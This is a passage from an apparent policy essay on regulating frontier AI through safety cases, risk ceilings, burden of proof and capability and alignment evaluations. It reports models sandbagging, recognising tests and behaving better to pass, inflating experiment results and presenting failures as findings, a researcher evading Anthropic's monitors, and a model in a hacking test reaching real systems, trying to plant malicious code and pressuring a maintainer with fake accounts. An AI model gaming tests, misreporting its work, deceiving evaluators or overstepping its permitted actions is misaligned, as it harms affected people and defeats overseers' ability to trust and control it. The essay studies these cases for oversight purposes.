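Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, shows how quickly inability arguments weaken. Opus 4 had handled tasks lasting tens of minutes. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. It also had the opportunity to take most of the actions Anthropic feared. Anthropic therefore assessed how likely the model was to attempt those actions and how likely an attempt was to succeed, much as in the worked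 example. Both assessments relied partly on tests of whether the model could act covertly, so an error in those tests would make both less reliable.

Anthropic applied the two assessments to six routes to harm and graded the factors that reduced the risk of each. For the route in which the model runs unsupervised inside the company, it listed one moderate factor and three weak ones. It reached its overall verdict, "very low, but higher than for previous models", by judgment rather than calculation. Although Anthropic considered this the best-aligned model it had released, it rated the risk higher because the model was more capable. It also acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

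In August 2026 Anthropic raised its general estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less flattering estimate, but a regulator would struggle to compare "low" with a numerical limit such as 1 in 1,000.

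An outside body can also write the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As part of METR's work that spring, one of its researchers got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but METR (2026) judged that current models would find this very hard.

### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of the method, objected in 2011 that safety arguments often leave out important dangers. Clymer and colleagues add that evaluators may not notice the gaps. Confirmation bias makes such omissions likely, because an engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

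The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. METR used a milder form of the same reasoning when it relied on a few uneventful weeks of public use. It was open about this, but a model that was waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm would also have an uneventful record.

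Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which concentrate on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, so that the evaluator hears both sides. They suggest that regulators fund these experts so that at least as much effort goes into finding faults as into arguing that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave never meant them to be used alongside safety cases. This is a weak reason not to try the combination for AI, where the hazards are much less familiar than an aircraft's. METR's reviews already do part of what a risk case would do. METR caught the kind of omission that worried Leveson when it pointed out that AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

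Feakins and colleagues' deeper complaint is that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the practice. The usual reason for recommending safety cases is that they have worked in other industries. If AI developers leave out the techniques used there, that record is little evidence of how well their versions will work. Besides the focus on the moment of release, Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals to write a separate safety case for each stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They also reject the idea that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They argue that a more capable system needs a more careful organisation around it, and Anthropic's missing filters support this point.

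Some of these faults are already easing. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported how it had checked its training tasks before using them. The checks found many problems but missed others, which is useful for a regulator to know. Feakins and colleagues are less persuasive when they oppose turning parts of a safety case into fixed rules. They value the method's flexibility, but a regulator with few experts can enforce a rule such as "run a monitoring drill every month" much more easily than it can judge a 200-page argument. It could require both the drills and the argument.

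Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to writing safety cases. He thinks that doing so has bad "epistemic effects", meaning that it distorts the writers' judgment, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for the kind Greenblatt fears, a document that only confirms a decision someone has already made.

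A related view is that transparency should come first. If no company can yet make a convincing safety case for an AGI, requiring one by law may amount to a ban or produce a bad document, but a disclosure law can produce useful information now. The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of Anthropic's reports but came to value them because the company revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

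Disclosure alone leaves the regulator to work out what the information means, so it makes sense to keep the structure of a safety case without requiring the developer to conclude that the system is safe. A developer whose evidence shows only that the risk is probably below 5% could make that its top claim, set out the same sub-claims and defeaters, and leave the regulator to decide whether 5% is acceptable.

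## How low must the risk be, and who must prove it?

A developer may report that a system's risk is probably below 5%, but a regulator cannot act on that figure without a standard to compare it with. Regulators in other fields use four main kinds of standard. They can set a numerical ceiling, require the developer to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, insist that a new product be no more dangerous than the one it replaces, or ask whether its benefits outweigh its risks. A regulator also has to decide who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for an AGI.

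### Numerical ceilings

| Regulator | Risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive (HSE), UK | Death of a worker because of the job | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public because of an industrial hazard | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE | A single accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), UK | Accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year, with an objective of 1 in 10 million |
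| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, US | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 a year |

HSE first published such limits in 1988, on the recommendation of a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station. It based them largely on risks that people already put up with. The limit for workers was close to the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. HSE made the limit for the public ten times stricter, because other people impose the risk on them. The figure for 50 deaths came from studies of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks the government had decided to tolerate. ONR's inspectors expect new nuclear sites to meet the stricter limit for 100 deaths, and need not press for further improvements once the risk falls below the objective.

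The American regulator also wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face (Wasil et al., 2024, *Affirmative safety*). If other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, the ceiling for reactor accidents would be 1 in 2 million.

Some proposed limits for AI look loose compared with these figures. The company in the earlier example, which wanted an AGI to do its research, accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe in six months, or about 1 in 500 a year. If "catastrophe" means roughly 50 deaths, as in the US laws, that limit is ten times HSE's.

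A risk ceiling is public, and a developer cannot relax it by citing its product's expected revenue. But applying the ceiling requires estimating the risk. Nuclear engineers can do this by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves, which they know from decades of operation. AI developers have no comparable record of how often a model attempts sabotage or how often monitors miss it.

### Reasonable precautions and existing technology

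British law also requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even risks below the ceiling. A company can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model will help someone kill 1,000 people, and a new safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would save an average of 0.05 lives a year. At £2 million per life, roughly the value British officials use, that is worth £100,000, and a regulator might insist on the safeguard even at several times that price. If the model could instead kill all 8 billion people, the same safeguard would save 400,000 lives a year, worth £800 billion, and almost any precaution would be reasonable, including not building the model.

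In less extreme cases this standard is easier to apply than a ceiling, because an inspector can ask why a developer has not done something its competitors do. But if nobody knows how to detect a deceptive model, a developer could take every practicable precaution and still have a dangerous system. Britain therefore uses the duty and the ceilings together.

The third standard compares a product with what it replaces. French railway engineers, for example, must show that a new system is at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. This works for the mammogram reader, which a hospital can compare with its radiologists, but less well for AGI, because nothing quite like an AGI has been in use. A developer could compare each model with its predecessor, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have failed that test, because the company rated it riskier than earlier models. Comparing a model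 with competitors' products would be worse, because one reckless release would lower the standard for everyone.

### The balance in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the fourth standard. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Drug regulators make similar judgments. A cancer drug that kills 1 patient in 200 may still be worth approving if it saves many more. This standard has an advantage over a risk ceiling because it can allow more risk from a model that designs vaccines than from one that writes advertisements.

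But cancer patients accept the danger of treatment for a chance of being cured. A frontier model's customers and shareholders receive much of the benefit, while the risk falls on everyone, including people in countries that had no say. The bill doesn't require anyone to consider who gains and who might be harmed.

It also sets a lower bar for counting benefits than for counting harms. Any anticipated benefit can count, however small, but a harm must be foreseeable and capable of causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If a model caused 100 separate accidents with 40 deaths each, the 4,000 deaths would not add to its catastrophic risk.

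The definition also does not require cheap precautions once a model's benefits outweigh its expected harm. A model with benefits worth $50 billion and expected catastrophic harm of $30 billion would pass without a $10 million safeguard that could halve the harm, even though British law would require that safeguard.

The bill also doesn't specify what the benefits should be measured against. If an older and safer model already provides 90% of them, only the remaining 10% can justify the new model's extra risk. If the developer could make the new model much safer by waiting six months, the benefit of releasing it now is only that people get it six months sooner. A developer that counts the full value of its product will almost always find that the benefits outweigh the risks.

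The Department of Commerce could fix much of this, because the bill requires it to set minimum requirements for the assessments. It could require assessors to count only additional benefits and to recommend any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the harm it prevents. It is less clear whether the department could add a numerical limit on risk, since Congress would have defined acceptable risk as a balance between risks and benefits.

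### When the harm is extinction

The balance becomes very hard to judge if a system could kill everyone. Suppose a superintelligence would save a million lives through better medicine, but might also cause human extinction, killing about 8 billion people.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Do a million lives saved outweigh them? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | No |
| 1% | 80 million | No |
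| 0.1% | 8 million | No |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | Yes, easily |

Expected deaths equal lives saved when the probability of extinction is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. At 0.1%, expected deaths are eight times the lives saved, and at 0.001% they are less than a tenth. An assessor therefore has to know the probability to well within a factor of 100, which present evidence does not allow. Even for an ordinary failure, ruling out a rate above 0.001% takes 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can run such trials for extinction, so an assessor has to rely on an argument with several uncertain steps. In the research company's safety case, one doubtful assumption about the safeguards changed the estimated risk tenfold, and two such errors would change it by a factor of 100.

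The table also counts only people alive now. Extinction would prevent all future generations, and anyone who gives weight to them will want a much lower probability. If the system were expected to save a billion lives, however, the balance would allow an extinction risk of up to 12.5%. Few people would call that acceptable, which is a good reason to also set a maximum risk that applies however large the benefit.

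### Proposed limits and expert estimates

Wasil and colleagues want regulators to set a limit for each category of risk. As an illustration, they suggest 1 in 100,000 for major harm from AI-enabled biological weapons, for major harm from cyberattacks, and for widespread loss of control. They suggest 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination and for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock and for an unprecedented concentration of power. The limit for concentration of power seems too loose, since a group that used AI to seize power might be as hard to remove as a rogue system.

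A limit like this also needs a time period and a scope, which their table doesn't give. If 20 new models a year each carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of a widespread loss of control, the combined risk would be about 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE considers an accident with 50 deaths intolerable at that rate, and a widespread loss of control could kill far more people.

Experts' estimates of the danger from AI as a whole are much higher than any of these limits. Wasil and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at about 10–25%. Such estimates cover many systems rather than the single one in an assurance report, but even if a 10% risk were divided equally among 100 models, each would carry 0.1%, a hundred times the suggested limit for loss of control.

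Most of these numbers are informed guesses. A more careful method is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically in the world: 65%.
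2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. The steps make it easier to see where people disagree, but reviewers of the report still gave overall figures ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The Forecasting Research Institute found a smaller gap in a 2022 tournament, where the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

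The disagreement extends to whether developers can soon reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, though never zero. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that this would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful operation will be enough. Mowshowitz does accept that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems.

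A regulator could respond to these disputes by asking several independent assessors to each estimate the risk as a range, and requiring the upper end of every range to fall below the ceiling. Averaging the answers cannot settle the disputes. The requirement would reward developers for reducing uncertainty as well as risk. It would also block any system for which a credible assessor could not rule out disaster, which at present might include every superintelligence.

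### Affirmative safety

When estimates differ this much, who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Wasil and colleagues argue for "affirmative safety", under which regulators set the limits and a developer must show that its activities keep risk below them, waiting if the evidence is inconclusive. The evidence would cover the system's behaviour, inner workings and training, and the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

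Suppose assessors agree only that a model has between a 0.001% and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under affirmative safety with a limit of 0.001% (1 in 100,000), the developer could not release the model, because nobody has shown that the risk is that low. If the government instead had to prove that the danger was serious and close, the same evidence would probably be too weak to take the model off the market.

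One argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer has the model, the training records and the staff who understand them. Officials would have to obtain all this before they could prove anything. Nuclear and aviation regulators already put the burden on companies. Putting it on the government would also give developers a reason not to test for danger, because the government could use the results against them.

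Wasil and colleagues add that a poorly understood system is a risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had eroded its booster seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and, as with the Nimrod, those flights were a poor guide to the danger. An AI company whose agents have escaped a test without hurting anyone is in a similar position.

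### The bill Anthropic drafted

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that puts the burden of proof on the government. The text never names Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system escaping human control.

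The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington for the order, and the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Independent evaluators would check the largest developers' models every 180 days and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. But Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that an evaluator's warning would not be enough. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

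The word "imminent" may be a greater obstacle than the number of deaths. A 1% chance that a superintelligence will kill everyone five years from now means 80 million expected deaths, yet a judge could reasonably find that the danger is not imminent. By the time it was, the system might already have copied itself to computers that no court order could reach.

The quality of the government's evidence would also be a problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with Commerce but need no licence, and could be paid by the developers they assess. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Such checks would give the government little evidence to present to a judge.

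Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Cimino defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. But he agreed that the bar should not be so high that officials never use the power. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. California uses its thresholds mainly to decide what developers must disclose, and a threshold that is reasonable for that purpose may be far too high for stopping a dangerous model.

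Officials could plausibly abuse the power to stop an AI product. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. An official who can stop a product without giving reasons can also punish a company for political disagreements. A developer cannot easily defend itself against an unspecified accusation, and no developer can prove that its system will never do harm.

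Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, takes the danger of abuse seriously but would address it by letting the government take a model down first and then giving the company a quick challenge in court. This is better for irreversible harms, because a mistaken suspension can end in weeks. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders work roughly this way, although they too require a preliminary finding of imminent risk.

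Legislators could also divide the burden of proof. The developer would have to show that a system was safe enough before giving it access to the internet or to AI research. After that, the government could suspend the system by citing a specific warning sign, such as an attempt to disable monitoring, without having to prove that a catastrophe was coming. The developer would then have to explain the incident before resuming.

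### What delay costs

Requiring affirmative safety would sometimes keep useful systems from people who need them. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If a system could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 600,000 deaths that it could have prevented.

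On expected deaths alone, that delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. If the system could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 270. People who expect enormous benefits therefore have a serious argument against long delays, unless they also think the danger is large or give weight to future generations. Amodei thinks the danger is serious, and argues in the same essay that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. But he opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

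Delay also does less harm than these figures suggest if people can get some of the benefits from narrow systems or from models that assessors have already approved. A review need not take a year, either. On the first assumption, a month's review would lead to 50,000 more deaths, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 160,000.

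## What evidence could show what the system can do?

A developer who argues that a system cannot do serious harm needs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. These tests are much better at proving an ability than at ruling one out, because one success is enough to prove it, while a failure may mean only that the testers wrote poor instructions, stopped too early or picked the wrong task.

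### From failed tests to "it cannot"

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. Its testers first choose easier tasks that stand in for such an attack, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. For example, they can describe a known flaw in a web browser and ask the model to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take over the program. A model that fails this task is unlikely to manage an attack in which it must also find the flaw. But an intruder with a stolen password needs no exploit, so testers need a stand-in task for every route they can think of.

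Evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. They give the model tools, improve its instructions, train it further on similar tasks and let it use plenty of computing power. If its score is still rising when they run out of computing power, they have not found the limit of what it can do.

The report should also state how likely the system is to succeed at least once in repeated attempts. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that OpenAI gives its models 16 tries at attacking each of its simulated networks and records whether any try succeeds. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. The 56% matters more to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, so a report that gave only the 5% would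 understate the danger.

Finally, the developer sets its limit below the level it considers dangerous, to leave a margin for what the testers missed. The width of this margin is hard to measure. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how far apart they are.

The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has more natural units. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes 50% of the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the people whose times set the task lengths were unusually fast or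 slow, a model's horizon could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, according to ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If a developer set the danger level at 10 hours and measured its model at 5, the true figure could be 11.5.

All of this is harder with a general system, because nobody can list every dangerous ability or every route to it. Ability can also rise after release. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, at least as well as a paid professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8% with newer models and stronger agent software, over a period of eight months according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Linking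 agents into teams can raise ability further, so a developer should test the largest team it intends to allow. Its margin should also account for next year's tools.

### A hacking test with the wrong version

Anthropic considered the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that in April 2026 it launched a programme worth over $100 million to help secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen such tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

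The sceptics had read the scores correctly, but some of those scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. On other tests, both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them. A regulator relying on those results would have concluded that the two models were equally dangerous.

The highest possible score may also be well below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws, but estimates that only 60–70% of these flaws can lead to the required result. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model failed a third of the tasks even though the model had done about as well as possible.

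Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in *finding* flaws, because scores on every available test of this were already near the maximum. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic was also paying for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. To separate the model's ability from the amount of searching, a regulator could ask for the old and new models' results on the same budget.

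### A test of office work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt, no human help and about the same context as a new employee, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The work on every task would still have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

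Newer models did no better against the full standard in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met it. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark results, so a regulator who looked only at the index would have missed their failure to meet the standard.

These results are good evidence that the models could not yet replace Epoch AI's staff, but they do little to show that the models could not help someone do harm. A criminal can correct a model's mistakes and try again, and may need only part of the work done well. Epoch AI had also removed a simple chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. That makes sense for tracking what models still cannot do, but it makes failure on every remaining task weaker evidence of the models' limits. A developer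 should have to list the tasks it dropped and explain why.

Claims about automating AI research need especially careful tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, then submitted the inflated results. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on a model's own account of its performance.

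METR reached a similar conclusion about research judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scores on tidy benchmarks may therefore exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI reports from its internal work and 41 times Google's. Using the lower figures as a limit on danger would be risky, though, because an attacker breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether it has worked, which makes the task closer to a tidy benchmark than a research project is.

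### Why tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, was for a time the standard test of AI programming. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said the test had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which can inflate scores, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which can lower them. In a test for dangerous abilities, scores that are too low are the worse fault, because a dangerous model could be judged safe.

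Owen and Bye's test began to become less reliable before they had finished writing it up. By then, newer models' training data probably included the human researchers' paper, so a good score might have come from memory rather than invention.

Models also become too capable for existing tests to measure well. The tasks behind METR's original time horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a regulator had set a limit of 40 hours, this test could not have shown whether the model was under it.

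A regulator needs a supply of new, secret tasks, some of them too hard for any current model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute has built progressively harder tests since 2023. In one of its simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Someone also has to check the tests. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed and could not judge the other four because their makers had published too little.

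### Models that underperform on purpose

If a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, its failure on a test shows nothing about its limits. Models can sandbag when told to, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which some did so without being told. The evidence from ordinary testing is more reassuring. After using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, METR judged that the model was probably not sandbagging, though it found many cases of cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). This method depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting what the model is doing.

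Catching a sandbagging model is difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team of researchers trained two of five models to underperform on certain tests. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to identify which models were sandbagging. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. Flipping a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right.

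However, after the testers trained the models on a single correct example of the task, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. The same training also improved some of the honest models, so the team still had trouble telling the two groups apart. This matters less to a regulator than it seems to, because a regulator most needs to know the model's real ability, and the training brings that out whether or not the model was sandbagging.

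The result may not hold for more capable systems. The researchers had built in the underperformance, and it might be harder to train out of a model that underperformed to pursue its own aims. The tests also had clear right answers, so the testers could supply a correct example.

Psychologists have a simpler method for catching people who fake memory loss. On questions with four options, someone who knows nothing will get about 25% right by guessing. Someone who gets only 10% right over 100 questions almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* reports a test of this method on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers, so the method did not catch them. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor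 in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), suggests that such a pattern could itself be a sign of deliberate underperformance, but a more sophisticated model could imitate normal answers.

### Forecasts before training

If the report is due before training, the developer can train a series of small models by the same method, measure each one and extrapolate the results to the planned size. This works fairly well for estimating how accurately the large model will predict text, but it is much less reliable for particular skills, such as hacking.

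The other approach is to extend the trend from earlier models, but these forecasts can quickly prove wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in November Claude Fable 5.2 also scored higher on Epoch AI's general index than the earlier trend predicted. Other models fall below the trend, but a developer that prepares only for the expected result will sometimes have a model it is not ready to contain.

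A regulator could accept a rough forecast if the developer prepares for the high end of it. Mythos Preview may have been as much as 13 months ahead of trend in writing exploits, so the regulator could require the developer to secure its computers, before training begins, against a model with the abilities that the trend predicts for a year later. Tests partway through training would show whether the developer had still underestimated the model.

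### What a regulator could ask for now

None of the following requires a scientific breakthrough:

- the route to harm that each test stands for, and any known routes that no test covers;
- the exact version of the model, with its tools and the number of agents working together;
- every elicitation method the testers tried, including further training, with scores at several computing budgets;
- the result of every attempt, the tasks the testers dropped, and the highest score anyone could achieve;
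- the safety margin, and the evidence that it is wide enough;
- a repeat of the most important tests by outsiders, using tasks the developer has never seen.

Developers can already supply some of this evidence. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI answered METR's "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. The raw results of hacking and biology tests would have to stay confidential, because a successful attempt could serve as instructions. Repeat tests by outsiders are probably the most valuable evidence and the hardest to arrange, since the outsiders would need permission to train the model as well as question it.

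Better testing cannot make a false claim of inability true. An AGI's developer could claim inability only for harms that require rare expertise or very long projects, and a superintelligence's developer could claim it for even fewer. If a skilled person could carry out an attack, the developer would have to show that the attack was among the few things the system did badly, and that the system could not achieve the same result another way. Removing biology from the training data might make the system bad at biological attacks, but a system better than the best scientists might work out what was missing.

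Testers would also lose their best tool against sandbagging, because they cannot supply correct examples of a task that nobody knows how to do. A superintelligence that performed like a good human expert would look far weaker than it was. Some limits would still hold because they depend on the system's surroundings rather than its abilities. A system cannot send data over the internet from a computer with no connection, however intelligent it is. But for anything the system *could* do, its developer would have to argue that it would choose not to, or that something would reliably stop it.

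## What evidence could show how the system will behave?

Testing what a system will choose to do is harder than testing what it can do, because a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still misbehave in a situation nobody tried. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent" in *Investigating models for misalignment*. A developer can add evidence from past incidents, training records and the model's internal activity, and can offer a mathematical proof for some claims.

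### Behavioural tests and test awareness

In a behavioural test, testers give a model a job and an opportunity to misbehave, then count how often it does. They might ask it to repair a program by a deadline and leave an administrator's password where the model will find it. The count predicts behaviour in real use only if the model would act the same way when nobody was testing it.

A model that recognises a test can behave differently than it would in ordinary use. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity that went with recognising a test, the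 rate rose to about 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the suppression was only partial, or lower, because tampering with a model's internals can change its behaviour in other ways. Either way, the 0% result was very weak evidence of how the model would behave outside tests.

A more alarming case came from UK AISI's own tests in July 2026, when it measured how well several models with internet access could hack into simulated networks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, and in 9 of its 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Across all the models, UK AISI found such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst one, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts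 to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

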